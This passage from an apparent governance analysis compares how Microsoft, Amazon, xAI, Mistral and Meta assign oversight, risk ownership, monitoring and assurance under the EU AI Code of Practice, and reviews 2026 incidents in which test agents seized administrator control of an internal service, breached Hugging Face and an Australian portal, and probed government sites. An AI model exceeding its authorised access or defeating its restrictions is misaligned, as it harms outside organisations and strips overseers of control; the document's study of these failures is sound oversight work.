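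2. A model with frontier-level results gets a deeper assessment. For each dangerous capability, staff rate it low, medium, high or critical.
3. Staff add safeguards to a model rated high or critical until its rating falls to medium or low.
4. The evidence goes to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", with a recommendation on release.
5. These officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

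Microsoft also applies the first test to models it did not build, if it fine-tunes them with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft sells other developers' models alongside its own, and substantial changes to a model can create risks that the original developer never tested.

Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, and will not resume until it can. It does not identify who would order the pause. Anthropic dropped a similar unconditional commitment in February 2026.

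It also does not name the executive officers who approve releases. They are most likely Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Smith and Scott lead the Responsible AI Council, a group of corporate vice presidents from across the business that holds quarterly oversight meetings.

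Whether Scott or Smith decides matters for the ownership condition. Scott's post is close to the Code's examples of a risk owner, but Smith is responsible for legal and public affairs. If Smith or one of his delegates makes the final decision, the person who accepts a model's risks does not run the work that produced them. That may be a sensible check, but under the Code it counts as monitoring, not ownership.

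Below the council, division-level leaders put policy into practice, supported by a network of "responsible AI champions" in the product groups. Microsoft does delegate responsibility, but by business division, whereas the Code's examples are research domains and products. For two of the Code's four risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft is still researching how to evaluate models and what level of risk to accept, so the owner of either risk would have no settled standard to apply. The verdict on ownership is **arguable**.

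### Microsoft: monitoring, the board and internal audit

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, has a title that closely matches the Code's monitoring role, and nothing in it suggests that she runs research or product development. She reviews every change to the framework before Microsoft adopts it. The company's Office of Responsible AI also reviewed more than 450 cases of sensitive AI use between July 2025 and June 2026, about 30% of which involved AI agents or autonomous features.

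These reviews show that the company has staff for the work, but most of the reviews concern products, such as health care tools or workplace safety systems, rather than a new model's dangerous capabilities. For those capabilities, Microsoft requires internal experts independent of the development team to decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, but it does not make Crampton responsible for the assessments themselves. It is also unclear whether she belongs to the executive side or ranks just below it. Support and monitoring is therefore **arguable**, though Microsoft is closer to meeting the condition than Anthropic or OpenAI. It could settle the matter by making her a senior executive responsible for monitoring all four risks.

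The leaders of Microsoft's responsible AI programme regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. All its members are independent directors, according to Microsoft's *Board Committees*. Microsoft says the briefings are meant to provide "visibility into progress" and to include responsible AI in wider discussions of strategy and risk.

A committee needs a mandate to supervise, even if it receives regular briefings. Microsoft's corporate governance page lists this committee's responsibilities as environmental sustainability and corporate social responsibility. Social responsibility usually refers to matters such as emissions, human rights and charitable work. It could also cover preventing a model from helping with a biological attack, but a director reading that description might not expect to examine how the company tests for this. The frontier framework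 mentions "board oversight" without naming a committee, so the Audit Committee could equally have the task. Oversight at Microsoft is therefore **arguable**, and a sentence in either committee's charter would probably settle it.

Assurance is also **arguable**, but the evidence is slightly better than at Google. Microsoft explicitly makes its framework subject to "independent internal audit", whereas Google has an audit department with no published link to its safety policy. However, Microsoft has not published whether its auditors have examined the frontier process, what they looked for or which directors received their findings.

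Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that test AI systems generally, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. As at the other companies, these evaluators examine models rather than the company's whole system for managing risk.

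### Amazon and the standing machinery of a listed company

Large listed companies already have most of what the Code's oversight scheme needs, because they use the similar Three Lines Model for financial and operational risk. Nasdaq, where Microsoft and Amazon trade, also requires an audit committee of independent directors.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers have made little use of this experience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored published policies on four subjects. A policy that combined the best practices found at any company would have scored 75% on risk governance, but the median company scored 20%, the widest gap of the four. On risk analysis, the figures were 39% and 17%. One explanation in the study is that companies can copy governance from other industries but still have to invent parts of risk analysis. If so, low governance scores are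 easier to excuse at a start-up than at a company that has run audit committees for decades.

Existing board oversight and internal audit do not automatically cover systemic risk. As at Alphabet, directors may look only at what could harm the company. Internal auditors work from an annual plan, which includes a new kind of risk only if someone proposes it. Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have an internal audit department.

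Amazon's safety policy, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, deals mainly with its models. Amazon describes it as a set of protocols to ensure that its models do not expose capabilities that could create severe risks, and based it on commitments that governments and AI companies agreed to in Seoul in 2024. In an account of its own practices for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon reports that it sets Critical Capability Thresholds for the main categories of risk and tests its Nova models against them.

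A threshold for when a model needs stronger protection does not determine who supervises the people applying it, or who would tell the board that the tests had become too easy. The verdict for Amazon on all four responsibilities is **not shown**. It is provisional because it rests on the safety framework and the OECD submission, and a committee charter or proxy statement could improve it. The gap should be simple to close, since Amazon needs to connect the policy to bodies that a company of its size already has. It could add systemic risk to one committee's charter and to the internal audit plan, and name the executive who owns the risk and the one who monitors it.

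### xAI: "risk owners" inside SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, but xAI (2026) still issues its safety policy in the name of xAI LLC. The current version took effect on 30 June. In the previous version, from December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's SB 53. That version discussed two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, while the current one covers all four of the Code's risks and cites the Code as the source of its terminology.

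xAI has also adopted the Code's rule on decisions almost word for word. It will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It carries out a full risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident. In its section on accepting risk, however, it does not identify the person or group that makes the determination.

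In the section on incidents, xAI designates "risk owners" who are responsible for reducing identified risks and watching for critical incidents or imminent threats. Warnings can come from internal tests, automated alerts, employees, users and public comments on X. If xAI finds that a running system would unjustifiably increase a risk, it may temporarily shut the system down.

This matches the part of the ownership condition on serious incidents, for which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly made an executive responsible. But xAI's risk owners could be the research or product executives the Code describes, or engineers who each handle one kind of threat. The verdict on ownership remains **not shown** until xAI publishes their rank.

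Risk owners can reasonably watch for incidents, but the Code requires someone else to check their work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a set of grades from seven outside experts, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If the experts were right, an executive responsible for monitoring would have had few people to do the checking. Support and monitoring is **not shown**.

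The index also criticised xAI for having no procedure that linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision on release. The panel's evidence ended on 3 June, before the current framework, and xAI has since made an acceptable result a condition of public release. This addresses the criticism on paper, but does not show whether xAI would hold back one of its own models.

The SpaceX acquisition complicates oversight. An American limited liability company does not need a board, because its owners can manage it themselves or appoint managers. If xAI LLC is the Signatory and has no board, it may have no supervisory side of its own. A committee of SpaceX's board would then have to qualify as a suitable independent body, as Alphabet's committees may have to for Google. Its members would need to be independent of Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX and signed a White House agreement on AI on xAI's behalf in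 September.

xAI describes governance practices that include legal and compliance reviews, in language close to OpenAI's. Such reviews are checks by management. They are useful, but they do not supervise the executives or provide independent assurance to those who do. xAI's security controls undergo outside SOC 2 Type II evaluations, which cover only part of systemic risk. Oversight and assurance are both **not shown**. SpaceX could improve the position on oversight by publishing a committee charter that covers xAI's models, and that committee could also receive the audit reports.

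### Mistral and the rules for smaller firms

Mistral has signed the Code but seems to have published almost nothing about how it manages systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute graded it F on both safety frameworks and governance and placed it last of nine companies. The institute's main advice to Mistral was to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but not Mistral.

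Mistral did not submit the institute's survey, where it could have explained unpublished arrangements, but this is weak evidence about what it does internally or has told the AI Office. The Commission's list also does not show whether Mistral signed the chapter as a provider of a model with systemic risk or as a provider for which the chapter is optional.

If the chapter does apply, Mistral's size may affect what it has to do. The Code gives easier terms to companies up to the size of small mid-caps. Under the Commission's limits, these have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A company generally loses the status only after exceeding the limits for two consecutive accounting periods.

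Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so its balance sheet must be well over the limit. It could still qualify if it has few enough staff and a low enough turnover. The Commission's list does not record Signatories' size, and Mistral's eligibility is an open question. Even if Mistral qualifies now, it will lose the easier terms if it keeps growing.

Under those terms, Mistral could qualify for the presumption with very few appointments, since it would need neither a board committee nor an audit department. It would still need a risk owner on the usual terms. A founder who leads research could fill that role, but giving the same founder the monitoring task would be unwise, even if the wording for smaller firms allows it.

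Mistral has made one further public commitment since November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of President Emmanuel Macron in which companies promise shutdown mechanisms for their AI systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks effective means of enforcement. The call also leaves open the Code's question about oversight roles, since a shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone has the authority and information to use it. All four responsibilities at Mistral are **not shown**.

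### Meta's duties without a signature

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not release it from Article 55. If it supplies a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same duties as any Signatory and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them.

Refusing to sign the Code may bring closer supervision. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. UGGC Avocats wrote that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that did not join.

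Commitment 8 could still affect Meta indirectly. In its guidelines for providers, the Commission suggests that companies outside the Code do a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. A missing risk committee would count as a gap. Meta could answer that Article 55 does not require such a committee, and the AI Office would probably have to show that its absence had led to poor assessment or weak safeguards. A Signatory without one would have to explain why its arrangement satisfied a commitment it had already made.

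Meta's allocation of responsibilities under the Code would have looked incomplete in the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute moved the company from sixth to fourth place, crediting it with a more detailed safety framework, but gave it a D+ for governance and advised it to establish auditing for the framework. The institute also found that Meta had undermined its reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. This affects the risk culture described in Measure 8.3, because staff who fear legal action are less likely to report problems.

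On 29 September Meta accepted a structure much closer to the Code. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Reports say he also drafted it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The accord has four layers, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, which can be set beside the Code:

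| Responsibility under the Code | Nearest part of the accord | What the Code's presumption would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | An independent board committee receives reports from the control teams and auditors | A mandate covering all the company's processes for systemic risk |
| Ownership | The company controls capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Executives from research or product who answer for the risks, with managers below them |
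| Support and monitoring | An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix problems | An executive without research or product duties |
| Assurance | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work | A report on whether the whole process is adequate, not only the existing controls |

The accord is stricter than the Code on outside assurance, which the Code calls for only "as appropriate". But the accord creates no legal requirements, and President Donald Trump described it as morally binding. Signatories to the Code send the AI Office a document setting out how they have applied the four layers, but no regulator receives one from Meta.

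A committee of Meta's board would face the further difficulty that Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The Code does not disqualify a board for this reason, and directors may still be independent of the executives in their daily work. But they are in a weaker position than the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whom Sam Altman cannot remove by himself.

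If Meta carries out the accord, its oversight and assurance could come close to meeting the Code's conditions. Ownership and monitoring would need more work, because the accord does not assign either to a particular kind of executive. Meta could publish the names of the executives responsible for each risk and appoint a chief risk officer outside the teams that build its models. It could then present these arrangements to the AI Office as part of its alternative means of compliance, without signing the Code.

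## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of who was responsible

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were training or testing accessed external computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and reports of similar breaches by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models followed. Company policies set out who should act when something goes wrong, and the incidents provide evidence of who did, though most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

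### A chronology of OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI has disclosed the most, mainly in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026). The table combines that report with OpenAI's dated posts and, for September, ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). It matches each event to one of the Code's four responsibilities.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Responsibility | What is not public |
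|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access | Support and monitoring | Which team it was and whom it told |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that stopping it "was not required" | Ownership, which includes incident response | Whether any executive knew |
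| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, repair it and resume testing | Ownership | Who approved the restart |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | None inside OpenAI | – |
| 19–21 July | After a new alert, OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and goes public | Support and monitoring, then ownership | When the chief executive and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) first heard |
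| 21–28 July | OpenAI says that it is briefing the SSC and that the committee oversees its review | Oversight | What the committee asked for or decided |
| 23 July–28 August | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved, pauses other training and restarts its largest run | Ownership | Who made these decisions |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish an outside analysis | Assurance | Whether any outsider examined the decisions made before the breach |
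| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Ownership | Whether the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) asked for this |

Someone at OpenAI noticed the problem in late May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Almost six weeks later, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The executive who holds the Code's monitoring role would be well placed to pass one team's discovery to another, but OpenAI's account does not mention anyone in this position.

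On-call staff normally make the first decision about an alert, and the Code allows this delegation, but they need to know when to refer a decision upwards. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. OpenAI has since conceded that its rules were not clear enough, and it is specifying which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

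The restart on 7 July came after staff had blocked the weakness they knew about, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's developer. They handled the outage as a security incident, but the company did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour implied about the models. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that even after the breach it at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in unacceptable ways. This distinction affects who is responsible, because a security team can close a loophole without asking whether the research leaders should still be running the model.

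### What the Safety and Security Committee was told

OpenAI has described the committee's part in several ways. When it disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new infrastructure controls (OpenAI, 2026). A few days later, a spokesperson said the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI promised to go through the results with the SSC and the SAG once the review was complete. The technical report states that the company's investigation and remedies "have been subject to review" through its governance processes.

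These descriptions can all be true, but receiving briefings is a much weaker form of oversight than directing an inquiry. They all concern the period after OpenAI had recognised its role, and none mentions a question the committee asked or a change it required.

It is still unknown whether the SSC knew of the earlier failures, as Not For Private Gain complained in September. According to OpenAI's account, the leaders who responded on 5 July did not know about the message board, so they could not have told the SSC about it. They did know that agents had taken control of an internal service, which was serious enough to mention to a safety committee. The team that noticed the agents in May might also have reported them through another channel.

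The committee's chair is entitled to whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but this does not help if nobody informs the directors. The SSC's power to halt a release also helped little here, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Under the Code, it is more useful to ask whether the committee knew how OpenAI monitored its models. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor the models' reasoning during the tests that led to the breach, although it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for those tests. Because this was a standing choice about the risk process, an overseer could have questioned it without hearing about any particular incident. OpenAI's oversight still gets the verdict *fits*, which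 is based on the SSC's mandate, but the incident gives the AI Office good reason to ask what information the committee received.

### Outside reviewers and the limits of their task

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to study how the agents had behaved. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the week it took OpenAI to recognise its role.

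Their subject was also the models' conduct, while assurance under the Code concerns whether the company's processes are adequate. CrowdStrike's work may have covered more, but outside lawyers hired the firm to assist them, and OpenAI has not said whether CrowdStrike reported to the SSC. OpenAI wrote that it was separately reviewing its own response to such incidents, so OpenAI itself is examining the decisions most relevant to Commitment 8.

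Shah reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the agents' complete records so that independent researchers could establish what had happened. Withholding such records can be justified because they contain working methods of attack. But OpenAI could still have given one trusted reviewer the internal messages and decision logs from May onwards, and asked them to report to the committee.

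### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After 20 July, OpenAI first halted research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 23 July it had reported shutting down work on the family of models mainly responsible, though staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It resumed its largest planned run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

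On 7 August, OpenAI made a separate decision to slow development of Astra, a model that had not taken part in the intrusion, after determining that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the US administration. Under that policy, the SAG decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is close to the Code's monitoring role. Slowing development was the risk owners' responsibility.

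The second pause came in late September, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites. On the day of the disclosure, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. Outsiders had again found something worth the attention of OpenAI's supervisors. OpenAI later chose Transluce as one of its embedded assessors.

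OpenAI then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to ABC News, the company said it had to balance the model's greater ability to complete tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that staff at OpenAI can influence a release, because the company delayed the launch before the new model had caused any known harm outside the company. Saachi Jain, whom ABC News describes as head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. She seems to have succeeded the executive who left that post in July, but her title does not show whether she reports to a research leader.

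In its posts, OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we". Its policy gives the final decision to the chief executive or a person he designates, and Sam Altman publicly defended the August slowdown as keeping a promise. The SSC may have asked for any of the pauses, but the two formal requests for delay that its chair described in court came before May 2026, so they were not for these pauses.

### Anthropic, Google and the Australian portal

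According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's incident. This monitoring took place after the event, but it was thorough, and Anthropic published what it found.

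It is not known who ordered the search, or whether the board's safety and risk committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust heard of the breaches before the public did. Anthropic's published approval stages cover Risk Reports and releases, so it is also unclear who approves a test's set-up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic took the position that it did not need to pause its most capable models if staff followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That judgement belongs to the risk owners, as did OpenAI's decision to pause.

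Google confirmed only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May. The public record does not show when Google discovered the breaches, whom it told or which executive was responsible for the response. The verdict on Google's ownership therefore remains *not shown*.

Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests at Google and, according to ABC News, in the earlier cases too. Its spokesperson said that a breach by a Meta model involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers. Hiring a supplier does not transfer risk ownership, which the Code assigns to the Signatory's own executives. The firm that runs a test also cannot provide assurance about whether it was safe to run.

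In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June to a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government said the portal held only aggregate data and the agent had not reached any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a call with Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. ABC News gives the date of the access but not when OpenAI discovered it or notified Australia, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

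The Code expects risk owners to handle incident response, which includes notifying victims, but Commitment 9 sets deadlines only for reports to regulators. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review was uncovering other cases and that it would notify the owners of affected services directly. Its new incident plan is also meant to clarify who decides on such notices. A fixed deadline for telling victims would address Albanese's complaint better than only clarifying who decides.

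### The five-day deadline

The Code's reporting rules, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, tie the deadline to the type of harm. A Signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within:

- two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain violations of fundamental rights.

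The days run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough, so the company cannot wait for a complete investigation. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

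OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. If the rules applied, the initial report was due by 25 July. If OpenAI used all the time allowed, updates were due by 22 August and 19 September. The deadline for the final report is less certain because it depends on when the incident was resolved, and an incident counts as resolved only once the company has adopted corrective measures. If OpenAI considered the incident resolved when it restarted its largest run on 28 August, the final report was due by 27 October. But it was still revising its incident procedures at the end of August, so it could argue for a later date.

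In practice, OpenAI informed the Commission early. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, this means by 21 July. But an informal briefing need not contain everything that an initial report requires. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training company, reported a formal filing, though searches found no confirmation from OpenAI or the Commission.

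The deadline could also have been earlier. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 10 July, a day before the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. But it was more probably a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code has no separate deadline for near misses, and data on them go in the report on a related serious incident.

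The Code does not specify whether an engineer's, an on-call responder's or an executive's awareness counts. If only senior staff count, a company that handles internal warnings badly gets more time to report. The reporting rules in Commitment 9 therefore depend on how the company allocates responsibilities under Commitment 8. Help Net Security describes a partial remedy: staff and contractors of model providers can report concerns to the AI Office through an anonymous channel.

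### Whether a test can be a reportable incident

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents of this kind (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Hardwareluxx, drawing on a Euronews report, explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubted that the Act applied, but a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and this affected the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

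The Code's text favours reporting the Hugging Face incident. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the recitals include development before a model is on the market. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. OpenAI tested it with reduced safeguards, but the glossary generally treats such versions as part of the same model.

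The argument is weaker for the research prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to place it on the market, so it is debatable whether its tests count as development before a market launch. A similar incident involving only such a prototype might fall outside the rules, even if the harm were identical. The Act's definitions also prevail over the Code's where they conflict.

The location of the incidents adds to the doubt. The Code's reporting deadlines have no territorial limit, but the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. Many European developers use Hugging Face, so it is easy to argue that the incident there affected that market. The Medicare breach seems to have affected only Australia. On the Commission official's reading, OpenAI would probably not have had to report that breach to the AI Office.

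Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August, some of them about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. In October Euronews reported that the Commission had found the voluntary accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had demanded more information. The subjects match, so this demand may be the same as the August requests. The Commission had not found any breach of the Act when Hardwareluxx reported on the requests.

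### OpenAI's explanation and the critics' reading

OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test tasks were impossible, the models kept trying anyway, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. The models also found previously unknown weaknesses in the software. OpenAI admitted it had missed early signals. In its technical report, it wrote that some of these "could have triggered an earlier response", while in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have".

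Critics consider the breach foreseeable. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called it a governance failure "rooted in private decision-making", because OpenAI had chosen the model, the test and the reduced safeguards. Not For Private Gain quoted an OpenAI employee who admitted that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had failed to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) noted that the report left open what governance structures the industry should adopt.

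The record supports the critics on foresight. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had direct evidence that its agents could defeat their restrictions, even though the company could not have predicted the exact route the agents took. The breach of the Australian portal on 18 June also makes it harder to describe what happened in July as an isolated accident.

Branch went beyond the evidence when he wrote that OpenAI's choices "presumably landed on Altman's desk". Altman may have approved the general approach to testing, but OpenAI has identified who made only one decision, the advice of 27 June, which came from on-call staff. This is a concern because on-call staff are not the Code's risk owners.

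OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim does not show that its July system would have caught the agents. It does suggest that wider monitoring would have been worthwhile. OpenAI has not said who decided to leave the tests unmonitored, or whether anyone outside the research organisation reviewed that decision.

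## Common gaps, differences and what providers may have to change

Across seven Signatories and four responsibilities, the public evidence supports a verdict of *fits* in only one case. Amazon's verdicts are provisional, and Meta has none because it has not signed the Code.

| Company | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Arguable | Arguable | Not shown | Not shown |
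| OpenAI | **Fits** | Arguable | Not shown | Not shown |
| Google | Arguable | Not shown | Arguable | Arguable |
| Microsoft | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Amazon | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| xAI | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Mistral | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Meta | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

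### Where the gaps fall

Of the 28 verdicts, ten are *arguable* and 17 are *not shown*. Four companies reach *arguable* or better on oversight, three on ownership, two on support and monitoring, and two on assurance. The order is the same without Amazon, xAI and Mistral, which account for 12 of the 17 *not shown* verdicts. But the differences are small, and ownership could match oversight if Google named the executive who accepts Gemini's risks.

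Oversight is better documented than the other roles because securities rules oblige listed companies to disclose who sits on their boards and committees, and two attorneys general published the terms of OpenAI's arrangement. From these disclosures, outsiders learn more about who the overseers are than about what they have to do. No comparable pressure has made companies disclose whom their head of safety reports to. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have suitable directors, but none has published a mandate that clearly makes them responsible for the company's systemic risk processes.

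Companies describe how they approve a release in more detail than any other part of ownership. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all publish the steps and the rank of the people who make the final decision. They fall short on the rest of the ownership condition. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named an executive responsible for serious incidents, and harmful manipulation often has no clear owner. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, Microsoft is still researching how to evaluate it, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it.

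Gaps in monitoring and assurance depend on the type of company. All four *arguable* verdicts on these responsibilities went to Google and Microsoft, which had compliance staff and internal auditors long before they had frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI put more effort into unusual top-level governance bodies and lack some of the most conventional oversight posts.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

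In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the safety policies of eight developers with the Code. Its table summarises the Code's measures beside each company's policy, under headings that include decisions, advice and challenge, audit, oversight and culture. The table gives no scores and does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral. The institute found no published safety framework for three of the eight, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

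| Company | Decisions and oversight in the institute's comparison | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then the board and the Trust review before the company proceeds | The board and the Trust usually receive the decision after the executives have made it |
| OpenAI | Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the Safety and Security Committee may reverse the decision | A second framework gives EU oversight to the board of the Irish subsidiary |
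| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve response plans and review how staff carry out the framework | The framework no longer names any council |
| Meta | A leadership team decides, but its membership is unclear | A newer framework has its own section on governance |
| xAI | No oversight body, and no explicit procedure for release decisions | An acceptable level of risk is a condition of release, but the framework does not identify who determines it |

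The institute listed version 3.0 of Google's framework but took the councils from version 2.0, so its entry for Google may already have been out of date. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2 divides the governance process into three stages. It covers how Meta monitors and manages risk as it develops and deploys its most advanced models, which is more than the institute found in version 1.1 of the earlier framework.

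The institute's findings on audit support the low verdicts on assurance. The audits in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies covered security, Google mentioned auditing only as one example of a safeguard, and Meta and xAI did not mention it. None of the five policies provided for an audit of the whole risk process. This support is not fully independent, because the institute relied on earlier versions of some of the same documents.

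For the other responsibilities, the comparison uses looser criteria than the Code. The institute's summary of the monitoring role omits the ban on also running research or product development, so the comparison lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer under that role regardless of the officer's other duties. It also lists OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group there, although the presumption requires an individual executive. The oversight row includes Google's councils, whose members help manage the unit they review. The comparison is a good guide to what each company had written down in 2025, but it cannot show whether a body meets the Code's conditions.

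The institute also looked at risk culture, which Measure 8.3 covers. Anthropic's policy included anonymous reporting channels and barred non-disparagement clauses that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI let employees read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The institute found no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation in Google's or Meta's framework, although large companies may well have such rules in their general staff policies.

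### What an allocation clause looks like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains a clause that a company could adapt. METR wrote the framework for a hypothetical developer, basing it first on the third draft of the Code and then on the final text, and later added California's SB 53. METR marks which passages come from each source. It warns that the framework may not fully comply with either the Code or SB 53, and that it is not what METR would recommend if there were no legal requirements.

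The clause assigns the four responsibilities as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a board-level committee or another independent body that meets at least quarterly. Its members have enough expertise in risk, and they take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive.
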